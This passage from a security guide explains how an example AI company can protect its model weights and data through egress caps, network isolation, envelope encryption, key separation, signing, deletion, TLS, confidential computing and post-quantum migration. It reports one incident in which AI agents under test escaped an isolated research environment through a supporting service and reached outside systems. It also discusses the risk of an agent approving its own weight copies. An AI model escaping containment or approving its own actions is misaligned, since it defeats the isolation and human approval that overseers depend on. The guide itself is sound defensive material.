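Anthropic describes the control without giving the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In February 2026, it described the weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Weights that large would take longer to steal than the example company's. At 1 Mbit/s, transferring 2 TB would take 185 days, while transferring the company's 140 GB would take 13 days.

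Anthropic has since built a system that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and by October 2026 a prototype was running on its live service. Anthropic developed the system to detect attackers who secretly alter or replace a model. In principle, the same kind of check could also expose an intruder who disguises pieces of the weights as answers, since the model would not have produced them.

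The SL5 draft requires hardware to cap how fast data can leave each weight enclave, so the cap holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Each laboratory sets the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Thiergart and colleagues also require defences such as accounting for bandwidth use and looking for hidden data.

To keep the cap low, they suggest doing more of the work inside the enclave. A laboratory could remove the model's long intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many test results into one summary. A protected model could also send out only a short experiment plan for less capable models outside to follow.

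According to the draft, the hardware cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and other controls are needed otherwise. The cap wouldn't work for the example company with 10 million answers a day, which would have to rely more on preventing intruders from reaching the weights at all, for instance by keeping them encrypted and letting almost nobody read them.

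### OpenAI's network changes after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested in an OpenAI research environment that was meant to be isolated got out through a supporting service and reached outside systems.

OpenAI responded by narrowing or removing outgoing network access across its research clusters and changing its alerts and automated security tests. It is restricting the remaining traffic to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. The restriction also covers indirect paths, such as private links and cloud services that could forward traffic elsewhere.

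The rules are strictest for high-risk work and for code that OpenAI doesn't trust. Technical controls block these jobs from any direct or indirect internet connection, so they can get web material only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research jobs can use that service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the specific use.

Each of the two layers of network control around high-risk code should still block traffic if the other fails. This works only if the layers don't share a weakness. For example, if two firewalls took their rules from the same management system, anyone who controlled that system could open both. OpenAI enforces its restrictions with both network gateways and independent firewalls.

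OpenAI now plans for the possibility that an attacker will take over a whole cluster, and it monitors even the approved connections for intrusions, signs of theft and unusual volumes of data. Its changes to the supporting services are meant to ensure that none of them offers an easier way out than the guarded routes. Several of these changes were still under way when OpenAI described them in August, and readers can't tell from its description how well they will work against the next capable model.

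An engineer at the example company can check its supporting services in an afternoon by listing every service that a training job can contact, then every address that each of those services can contact. Suppose the list includes a licence server for a commercial data-cleaning tool, and the server connects to the tool's supplier over the internet once a day. Every training job can then reach a machine with internet access, even though the jobs have none themselves. The company could ask the supplier for a licence that works offline, or move the tool to the staging area and clean the data there before admitting it.

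## Protecting data at rest

The example company's firewall and limits on outgoing traffic do not protect a drive that someone carries out of the building, or a copy of the weights that nobody has listed. The company therefore has to find its copies before it can encrypt them or decide who may read them.

### Where the data is

Most organisations know about their main storage. They forget other places more easily:

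| Place | What ends up there | Why people overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | A nearly complete model in each one | The training program saves them automatically |
| Caches | Copies of datasets and weights on the training machines' own drives | Software makes them to save time and often leaves them there |
| Notebooks | Customer records printed below the code | Researchers think of a notebook as code |
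| Experiment logs | Sample texts, model answers, settings and sometimes keys | Most entries are only test scores |
| Backups | Old versions of everything, including files that staff have since deleted | A different team often runs them |
| Laptops | Samples that a researcher downloaded to try something out | The researcher meant to delete them the same day |
| Replaced drives | Whatever the drive held when it failed | They sit in a cupboard or go back to the supplier |

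A full training checkpoint of the company's model takes up 840 GB. If a run leaves 100 behind, they fill 84 TB, and any of the later ones would give a thief a working model. An engineer can find exact copies of the weights by comparing hashes, even if someone has renamed the files. A compressed or converted copy has a different hash, so the engineer should also look for unexplained files larger than a few gigabytes.

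Logs and notebooks need the same protection as the data used to produce them. NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so answers from tests on customer records belong in tier 3 with the records.

### What disk encryption stops

Disk encryption automatically encrypts everything a computer writes to a drive and decrypts it when the computer reads it back. This protects the data if someone steals the drive or a switched-off laptop, or if the owner returns a failed drive to the supplier.

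Disk encryption does not stop an intruder who logs in. Once the machine has unlocked the drive, it decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, including one that an intruder runs under a researcher's account. An administrator can copy the model weights in the same way, and the copy is readable if it goes to an unencrypted drive. Disk encryption also would not have prevented the exposure of 38 TB of data at Microsoft through a public link.

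A cloud supplier's "encryption at rest" may therefore protect less than customers expect. According to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, using its own internal key service. This protects customers if someone steals a drive from a data centre, but an intruder with a valid login to the customer's account can still read the files. To keep out some of the people who can log in, the company needs keys with separate access rules.

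### Envelope encryption step by step

In envelope encryption, a program encrypts data with one key, the data key, and then has that key encrypted with another, the key-encryption key, which stays in a central key service. To store a 4 GB file of training data, the program:

1. generates a random 256-bit data key
2. encrypts the file with the data key
3. sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts, or "wraps", it with the key-encryption key and returns the result
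4. stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file and erases the unwrapped one from memory

encrypted file = Encrypt(data key, file)

wrapped key = Encrypt(key-encryption key, data key)

To read the file, a program sends the wrapped key to the key service. The service checks whether the account may use the key-encryption key, logs the request and returns the unwrapped data key. The program then decrypts the file.

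The service handles only the small keys because sending it whole files would be far too slow. Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so encrypting the 140 GB of weights with it would take more than two million requests.

Large files also need to be split before encryption. In a blog post, Amazon Web Services recommends encrypting no more than about 64 GiB in a single operation with AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, so the weights would need at least three pieces. The example company uses 4 GB pieces, each with its own data key, which makes 50,000 keys for the training data and 35 for the weights. Before wrapping, the keys take up 1.6 MB in total.

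An intruder who takes over a training job can still read whatever the job can read. But the intruder has to ask the key service for each data key, so an account that normally works on one dataset and suddenly requests all 50,000 keys stands out in the log. The company can then block further requests at the key service, though the intruder keeps any keys already unwrapped.

### The top key and its backup

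A company can encrypt its key-encryption keys with another key, but AWS points out that the key at the top of the hierarchy has to remain unencrypted. This root key is usually kept in a hardware security module. AWS's modules never release root keys unencrypted, and they meet the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for encryption hardware and software.

The example company keeps one root key in such a module. The root key encrypts separate key-encryption keys for the weights, the public data and each customer, and those keys encrypt the data keys. A job that trains on public data has no permission to unwrap a customer's keys. The module makes the root key very hard to steal, but it cannot distinguish an intruder's valid request from a legitimate user's.

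If the company loses the root key, it loses all 200 TB. To guard against this, it can split a backup of the key among five people using Shamir's secret sharing. In simplified form, a computer picks a random straight line whose height at zero is the key, then gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can redraw the line and recover the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

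### Why corporate administrators should not hold the keys

If the corporate directory controls the key service, an intruder who takes over the directory can grant an account permission to unwrap keys. The encryption then fails to protect the data against a compromise of corporate IT, which the separate environment was built to withstand.

If the keys stay out of corporate IT, the company can also store one encrypted backup on corporate equipment, because corporate administrators can't read it. They could still delete it, so it should not be the only backup.

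The same division is useful inside the environment. AWS lets customers set separately who may manage a key and who may use it. The example company can divide the work among its four administrators:

| Role | Can unwrap keys | Can change key permissions | Can open the storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | Only for the data they need | No | Yes |
| Two storage administrators | No | No | Yes, but see only encrypted files |
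| Two key administrators | No | Yes, if both agree | No |
| Corporate administrators | No | No | Encrypted backups only |

Changes to key permissions need two approvers, because a key administrator acting alone could otherwise grant themselves permission to unwrap keys. The company also needs a reserve approver for when one of the two is ill.

Packt's *Cloud KMS best practices* recommends keeping keys in a separate project from the workloads that use them, and monitoring key deletions. A company that doesn't want to rely on the cloud provider can keep its keys outside the provider's systems, which AWS supports. The company then has to keep its own key hardware running, because jobs can't unwrap any more data keys if the hardware fails.

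### Changing the keys for 200 TB

Organisations change keys, or "rotate" them, to limit what one stolen key can open. Suppose the example company replaces the key-encryption keys for its training data. It could decrypt all 200 TB and encrypt it again at 2 GB per second:

200,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Or it could leave the files alone and wrap only the data keys again, at 500 per second:

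50,000 keys ÷ 500 per second = 100 seconds

The assumed 500 is modest, since AWS's *Request quotas* gives default limits of 10,000 requests a second or more, depending on the region.

Rotating a key in a cloud service may leave existing data encrypted under the old key. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* explains that rotation creates new key material for future use and keeps the old material for reading existing data. According to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*, some services automatically re-encrypt existing data keys with the new key version, while files in Cloud Storage stay on the original version. An administrator who rotated the key and then destroyed the old version would make those files unreadable.

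Google Cloud recommends rotating encryption keys regularly, but AWS argues that rotation adds little security for keys that can't leave the hardware, and offers it largely to satisfy auditors and regulations. Rewrapping takes the example company under two minutes, so it can rotate its keys once a year even if the security benefit is small.

The company must re-encrypt the data itself if an intruder may have the data keys. Wrapping a stolen data key again doesn't change it, so the intruder can still use it to decrypt the file. The company must also re-encrypt the data if a key-encryption key is stolen and the intruder could have copied the wrapped data keys, because the stolen key can unwrap those copies. A serious flaw in the encryption method also requires re-encryption. After suspected misuse of a key, Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* advises re-encrypting everything the key protected,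 then disabling the old key version or scheduling its destruction.

A reliable log can save most of those 28 hours. If it shows that the intruder unwrapped only 20 data keys, the company has 80 GB to re-encrypt, which takes 40 seconds. Without the log, the company has to assume that all 50,000 keys are compromised. But re-encryption protects only files that the intruder has not yet copied, and old backups stay exposed until the company re-encrypts or deletes them too.

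### Access rules and two-person approval

Permission to read a file should not include permission to change or delete it. At the example company, training jobs can add checkpoints but can't overwrite old ones, and test jobs can only read. Separate permissions limit the damage a faulty script or an intruder can do.

Copying the weights requires two people. The requester names the file's hash, the destination, the reason and an end time. A second person checks these details and approves the request, and the key service then lets one transfer job unwrap the 35 data keys until the approval expires. The keys cannot be unwrapped without this approval, so the control does not depend on everyone obeying a written rule.

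The servers that handle customer requests have to load the weights whenever they restart, perhaps in the middle of the night. Two people can therefore approve the exact software and destination in advance, and any change to either requires new approval.

The rule has to cover AI agents too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that US agencies published in October 2026 for organisations training or testing agents. The agencies single out the copying of model weights as a concern. If an agent works under a researcher's account, the company should require a physical security key for each approval, so that the agent can't approve its own request.

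### Hashes and signatures that reveal tampering

Hashing the 140 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, so the company can check them for changes every time a server loads them. But an intruder who can alter the weights may also be able to replace a hash stored beside them.

A digital signature prevents this if the signing key is kept elsewhere. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing a whole model. A program hashes every file, including the weights, settings and any datasets, then signs a list of the hashes. Changing, adding or removing a file makes the signature check fail. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't need to be repackaged.

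NVIDIA signs models in this format just before publishing them. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the recipient downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a program to verify the signature. Obtaining the certificate separately and keeping it is safer, because someone who controlled the download site could replace all three.

A signature made at publication can't reveal earlier tampering. The example company therefore signs each checkpoint it keeps, using a separate signing service so that the training job never holds the signing key. An intruder who controls the job could still submit an altered checkpoint for signing, but any change made after signing would cause the signature check to fail.

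NSA recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who revises it sign their revision. It also recommends keeping a signed record of changes that staff can add to but not edit. Before a training run, a program checks the certificate of the database that holds the data. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database.

Hashes also help with datasets that are only lists of web links. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures or text there, an attack called split-view poisoning. NSA reports that gaining control of enough links to poison a dataset can cost as little as $60. If the list's publisher includes a hash for each item, the company can discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This doesn't work for freshly crawled web pages, which have no trusted original to compare with.

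### Retention and secure deletion

Deleting old checkpoints leaves fewer copies of the model for an attacker to steal. The company might keep only the three most recent checkpoints and one from the end of each of four training stages. That would leave seven copies to guard instead of 100, and they would take up 5.9 TB instead of 84 TB. Hashes and approval records take up little space, so the company can keep them for years in case it has to investigate an old theft.

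Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the index, and overwriting it may not reach every copy. In a July 2025 draft, NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space that offers its user only 900 GB. Old data can remain in the other 124 GB. In the draft, NIST also advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, and against relying on shredding except for the least sensitive data.

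Cryptographic erase destroys the key instead of the data and takes a fraction of a second. It may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers can't get at the physical drives. It works only if:

- the data was never on the drive in unencrypted form, unless someone properly erased the drive first
- every copy of the key is gone, including copies in backups

The example company's old storage fails the first condition because it held unencrypted weights. Encrypting those drives now and destroying the key would not be enough, so the company has to use the drives' built-in erase commands or destroy the drives.

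For newer data, the company can remove a departing customer's files by destroying that customer's key-encryption key, including its old versions. The key service's backups may hold a wrapped copy of the key, so the data isn't gone until those backups expire. Deletion also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the customer's records.

### The May 2025 guidance and what has changed since

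NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. Several name specific algorithms or standards:

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | Algorithm or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data | Strong encryption in storage, on networks and during processing | AES-256 |
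| Store data securely | Certified storage devices; security level 3 gives robust protection | FIPS 140-3 |
| Sign data | Signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge | FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 |
| Delete data | Cryptographic erase, block erase or overwriting before reusing or discarding a drive | NIST SP 800-88 |

The other practices cover reliable sources, integrity checks, zero trust, classification, risk assessments and ways to reduce the private information in a dataset. Masking, for example, replaces real names or numbers with realistic false ones. Differential privacy adds measured amounts of noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

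The guidance is a sound checklist for datasets, but it recommends encryption without explaining who should hold the keys, and it has no approval procedure for copying model weights. A company that follows only this guidance could leave its keys with the corporate IT administrators.

The agencies do not appear to have revised the 2025 document, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) still cites as part of NSA's work on AI security. However, the document's reference to the 2014 edition of NIST's deletion guide is out of date, because Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) replaced that edition that September. NIST said the new edition refers readers to other standards for most erasing techniques but gives more advice on cryptographic erase, including when an organisation may rely on it if the keys are managed outside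 the device.

The signature standards have become more pressing because the NSA has urged agencies that work with national security systems to upgrade to quantum-resistant encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. AWS's key service already supports ML-DSA, the signature method in FIPS 204.

### Common failures and how they show

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
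|---|---|---|
| Public storage link | Someone outside the company can open a file without logging in | Cancel the link and move public files to their own account |
| Key stored beside the data | A search of scripts and notebooks finds it, or jobs read files without any request in the key service's log | Re-encrypt the data with a new key and delete the old one |
| Unencrypted backup | A computer with no access to the key service can restore readable files | Encrypt files before backing them up and erase the old backups |
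| Backup that nobody can decrypt | A test restore fails even with the right permissions | Recover the missing key while the original data still exists |
| One person controls a key completely | The same name is on the lists of those who manage and use it | Divide the roles |
| Data that only seems deleted | The key service still has an active key for a former customer | Destroy every version of the key and wait for its backups to expire |

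The company can test for both backup failures in one session by restoring the same 4 GB file on two machines, only one of which has permission to use the key service. The file should be readable on that machine and unreadable on the other.

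## Protecting data in transit and while it is processed

Encrypting stored files protects them only until someone uses them. Data crosses cables, switches and sometimes other companies' lines on its way to a training job or a customer, and a processor has to decrypt it before calculating with it.

### Matching the protection to the route

The example company moves data along four main routes, and would add a fifth if it opened a second site.

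| Route | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's laptop to the gateway | TLS with a certificate on each side | The gateway has to recognise the company's own laptops |
| Storage to the cluster | TLS with a certificate on each side | Another machine could otherwise pose as the storage server or as a training job |
| Processor to processor | Encryption built into the link | Ordinary software could not keep up |
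| One site to another | An encrypted tunnel, with TLS inside it | The tunnel also covers programs that have no encryption of their own |
| Finished model to the serving systems | A signed, encrypted file sent over TLS, or a disk if there is no network link | The company rarely sends the weights, so it can afford a slow, supervised transfer |

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure websites, protects a connection between two programs, while a tunnel protects all the traffic between two network devices. The tunnel's protection stops at those devices, so an intruder on the local network at either end could read any traffic not also protected by TLS.

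TLS need not slow the storage link, because a computer encrypting at the 2 GB per second assumed earlier is faster than the company's 10-gigabit network. The stored files are already encrypted, but TLS also hides the requests and login tokens sent with them.

The weights should stay encrypted until they reach the serving machines. If a courier loses a disk of encrypted weights, whoever finds it cannot read them as long as the keys travelled separately. The development environment should start each network transfer, so that the firewall can block any connection started by internet-facing machines.

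### A TLS connection step by step

When a researcher's laptop connects to the gateway with TLS 1.3, the current version:

1. The laptop picks a secret number, calculates a public number from it and sends the public one.
2. The gateway does the same. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public number, and both arrive at the same shared key.
3. The gateway sends its certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to the gateway. It also signs a record of the exchange so far with the matching private key.
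4. The laptop checks the authority's signature, the name, the expiry date and the gateway's signature.
5. The laptop sends its own certificate and signature, and the gateway checks them. Ordinary websites skip this step.
6. Both sides encrypt everything that follows with keys derived from the shared one.

The first two steps work because some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. In a toy version, both sides start with the numbers 5 and 23, and "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23:

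laptop's secret is 7, so it sends 5^7 mod 23 = 17

gateway's secret is 3, so it sends 5^3 mod 23 = 10

laptop calculates 10^7 mod 23 = 14, and gateway calculates 17^3 mod 23 = 14

An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but needs one of the secrets to get 14. Anyone can find the secrets by trial and error here, but not with the enormous numbers that real systems use. Most systems now do an equivalent calculation with points on an elliptic curve, which gives the same security with smaller numbers.

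An intruder who has a forged certificate and gets between the laptop and the gateway, for instance by taking over a switch, can pose as the gateway. The laptop then sets up a properly encrypted connection to the intruder and sends it whatever the researcher types. The intruder cannot simply pass the login on and take over the session, because the gateway also requires a certificate from the laptop. The forged certificate cannot be used to decrypt recorded traffic either, because the shared key never depended on the certificate.

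Intruders who control a certificate authority can issue forged certificates. The AI environment should therefore have its own authority, and its machines should not trust the corporate one. Many companies install a corporate certificate on every laptop so that a security device can decrypt and inspect web traffic. If the dedicated laptops trusted that certificate, whoever ran the device could read their sessions.

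A correctly configured program will refuse a connection if the certificate has expired, even though the encryption is no weaker. A training job might then fail to save its checkpoints. The greater danger is that an engineer turns off certificate checking to get the job running again and forgets to turn it back on, after which the job accepts any certificate, including a forged one. Automatic renewal, with an alarm a few weeks before expiry, gives engineers much less reason to turn off checking.

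### Traffic inside the training cluster

Operators have often left traffic between training machines unencrypted, partly because they considered the locked machine room enough protection and partly because encryption would slow the traffic down. Network cards in a cluster copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's, and TLS software would force that data through the main processor.

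At every training step, each working copy of the example company's model produces about 140 GB of updates, as much data as the weights. Encrypting them at 2 GB per second would take 70 seconds, while the step itself takes ten. Splitting the encryption across 64 machines would reduce this to about a second, which would still add about 11% to the step unless encryption could overlap with the calculations.

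Newer AI processors encrypt these links in hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares four of Nvidia's B200 processors with and without encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between them. Encryption slowed large transfers by 11 to 12% when dedicated copying hardware handled them, and by about 18% when the processor's calculating units did. Small writes took about four times as long, which most affects "mixture-of-experts" models because they keep sending small pieces of work to specialised parts of the model on different processors.

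For the operation that combines the processors' updates, the paper gives a loss of about 10%, but the speeds it lists, 156 and 185 GB per second, differ by 16%. Taking the higher figure, suppose the example company's processors spend a fifth of each step exchanging data:

0.8 + 0.2 × (185 ÷ 156) ≈ 1.037

Training would take 3.7% longer, or a little over three extra days on a 90-day run. That delay is reasonable on rented machines, where strangers maintain the equipment. A company that keeps its machines in its own locked room and worries mainly about criminals could leave the processor links unencrypted and put the effort into its login system. These figures cover only NVLink. Traffic that leaves a group of linked processors for the wider cluster network needs separate encryption, in the network cards or switches, and the company should measure the resulting slowdown on its own jobs before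 a long run.

### The SL5 draft's rules for links

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes encryption mandatory on every link between AI processors in a weight enclave, a small network that holds the protected weights. It also requires protection from the host, the ordinary computer that controls the AI processor. The processor must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting its results before restoring that access.

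The draft requires traffic between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. The second device encrypts the already encrypted traffic, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one still has to break the other. The idea comes from the NSA's "Rule of Two". Each device must meet level 3 of the FIPS 140-3 encryption standard. Different manufacturers may still use the same chip or software library, so a buyer should ask which components each device uses.

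Any cable carrying enclave traffic out of a shielded area needs physical protection, even though the traffic is encrypted. The rules for government intelligence facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic.

No commercial processor yet offers everything the draft asks for. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, rely on security features in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI processor to control both functions itself. They also warn that a compromised host might leak data by running approved operations in a harmful order, which today's products do nothing to prevent. The processor's firmware might prevent this by checking the order of operations as well as each operation's signature.

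### Keeping data private during use

Some encryption methods allow computation on data that is still encrypted, but they are far too slow for training a large model. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted during training, and on an ordinary machine the operating system and its administrators can read them.

Confidential computing narrows this gap by processing data in hardware designed to keep it hidden from the machine's operator and operating system. The main processor runs a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An AI processor such as Nvidia's H100 can join this protected area.

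The operator still decides which virtual machine to start, so the data's owner needs proof that it is the right one. Attestation provides this, as a signed proof, made by the hardware, of which device and which software are running. When one of the example company's serving machines starts up:

1. The main processor takes a hash of the software in the protected virtual machine.
2. The key service sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
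3. The processor signs the hash, its firmware version and the random number with a key that the chipmaker has certified.
4. The virtual machine asks the AI processor for a similar proof and checks it.
5. The key service compares the results with its approved list and releases the keys to the weights only if they match.

*PAL*M* (2026) is a design for proving facts about how someone trained or ran a model. It depends on the fourth step and treats the connection to an H100 as untrusted until the protected machine has checked the processor's configuration.

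An administrator who copies the host's memory would then get only encrypted data. But confidential computing doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the training program, because that program runs inside the protected area. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) identifies the protected virtual machine as a critical point in Nvidia's system because it holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the AI processor and has full power to configure that processor.

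Part of the slowdown from confidential mode on Blackwell comes from the slower NVLink traffic described above, so jobs whose processors exchange data more often lose more speed. A model compressed to fit on one processor avoids the NVLink slowdown, which makes confidential computing easier to justify for serving than for a large training run.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on the protected areas of main processors. In both, the attacker fits a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way these processors encrypt memory: under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted data and works out secrets from the repetitions. In Battering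 RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same physical memory to reach data that should be inaccessible. A full fix requires new hardware.

The attacker has to open the machine, so a guarded data centre offers protection. But an attack on one machine can undermine trust in others. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract an Intel processor's complete certification key, on which its attestations depend. An attacker with that key could make an unprotected computer look like a protected one and ask a key service for the weights.

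*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so restricting physical access to the machine would not stop it. The attack takes over the small security processor inside the chip, then reads out the root secret used to derive the key that signs attestations.

The example company can reduce the danger by listing the processors it owns or rents and having the key service refuse proofs from any others, so that a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would be useless. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related approach, in which an organisation endorses machines, because a chipmaker's signature does not show whether a chip is in a guarded room or on an attacker's desk. With such a list, confidential computing is a useful extra layer against remote intruders and curious administrators, but it should not be the weights' only protection from someone with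 physical access to the hardware.

### Traffic recorded now and read later

TLS keeps recorded traffic secret only as long as nobody can compute the secret keys from the public ones. A large enough quantum computer could do this for elliptic curves and for RSA, an older method that is still common. No such machine exists yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if one is built.

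Files encrypted with AES-256 are much safer from quantum computers, because AES doesn't rely on this kind of calculation. But the example company's data keys travel to and from the key service over TLS. An eavesdropper who recorded those connections and later broke them could decrypt any files already stolen. The link to the key service should therefore be among the first the company upgrades, even though it carries very little data.

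Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable calculations with others that should resist attacks by quantum computers. The main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published lattice results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The most prominent is a quantum method for attacking the type of structured lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The company had shared the findings two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers.

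CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the method needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and those attacks are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The result matters because enlarging each structured component of the lattice would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding components of a fixed size, so the finding does not directly lead to a break.

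CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon and can't tell whether the improvements will threaten the standards in practice. It still recommends continuing the move to them, because quantum computers could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also advises choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a method quickly.

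### The warnings of December 2026

Two days later, US officials announced a different and more urgent problem. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA called for a faster upgrade of national security systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that their researchers separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding the methods and have moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

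Neither the companies nor the government has named the weakened methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. He points out that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves but still accepts RSA and the larger P-384 as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and large RSA keys. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken in the cryptographers' sense, which could mean that an attack exists but still takes a great deal of computing power.

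The example company can act without knowing who is right. If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to read some recorded traffic without a quantum computer, much sooner than anyone had planned for.

After assessing Anthropic's reported research, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their transition aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. The agency plans to retire the older methods sooner but has given no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

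Official deadlines for post-quantum migration are much later than those the AI companies have set themselves. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and their remaining systems by 2035. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain's NCSC responded to the lattice papers by advising organisations to keep to its timetable, which calls for them to have a plan by 2028, migrate their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. A company that takes the December disclosures seriously should treat these dates as the latest acceptable ones.

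Browser makers are moving faster. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on any website whose certificate depends on an authority with a P-256 key. Mozilla is also phasing out P-256 certificates in Firefox but hasn't set a date, according to UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning*.

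### How long the example company can wait

A common rule of thumb compares three periods: how long the data must stay secret, how long the migration will take, and how long until someone can break the old encryption. If the first two add up to more than the third, the company is already late.

Suppose customers' records must stay secret for 10 years, the migration takes 4 years, and a capable quantum computer is 12 years away:

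10 + 4 = 14 years, which is more than 12

Records sent today must stay secret until year 10, so they are safe from the machine, which arrives in year 12. But records sent over the old encryption just before the migration ends in year 4 must stay secret until year 14, and an eavesdropper could read them from year 12. Any customer records sent over the old encryption between years 2 and 4 could also be read before their secrecy period ends. The company therefore has to upgrade the routes that carry customer records within two years, even if the rest takes four.

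The weights are less demanding if a newer model will make them worthless in three years, since 3 + 4 is only 7.

The 12-year figure is a guess, and the December disclosures make it less reliable. If someone could break the old encryption in five years, customer records sent today would be exposed for the last five of their ten years. Migration can't protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded, so each month of delay adds to the traffic that may later become readable.

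### What to upgrade first

The quickest improvement is a hybrid key agreement, which combines an elliptic-curve calculation with ML-KEM. An eavesdropper has to break both to get the shared key. The NSA's recommended hybrids work only with TLS 1.3, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, but many servers can be upgraded just by changing their settings.

The example company first upgrades the key service and the transfers of customer records, then the gateway and any tunnel between sites. Once the upgrade works on a route, the company removes the old options there, because an attacker might otherwise force a connection back to the weaker method.

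Replacing certificates takes longer because every machine has to stop trusting the old authorities. A machine that still trusts one will accept a certificate forged in that authority's name. The company sets up a new internal authority with ML-DSA and reissues every certificate under it. For programs that don't yet support ML-DSA, Valsorda suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a temporary substitute. The company needs to handle its public website separately, before Chrome's March deadline.

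Hardware is the hardest to correct later. Some devices check their own firmware with a signature method fixed at the factory. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, these checks are among the NSA's priorities because owners may be unable to update them after purchase. The company should therefore require post-quantum firmware signatures in its next order for servers or network equipment.

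It should also ask for cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. The lattice results are a good reason for this, because the replacement algorithms may also have to be replaced one day.

A few machines will not support the new methods. If an old storage server can use only TLS 1.2, the company can put it on its own small network and let only a newer server connect to it. The newer server then handles the post-quantum connections to everything else.

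## Planning the audit and choosing the auditor

The example company's protections will weaken as people change things. For example, an engineer might open the firewall for a week and forget to close it, or a supplier might get an account that nobody adds to the list. A regular audit should find these changes, but the company first has to decide what the auditor will examine and who will act on the findings.

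### What to write down first

The plan for the company's first yearly audit might read:

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Could someone who controls a corporate account or laptop read, change or copy the weights or customer data? |
| Scope | The AI development environment, staging area, key service, serving machines and backups, plus every corporate system that can change any of them |
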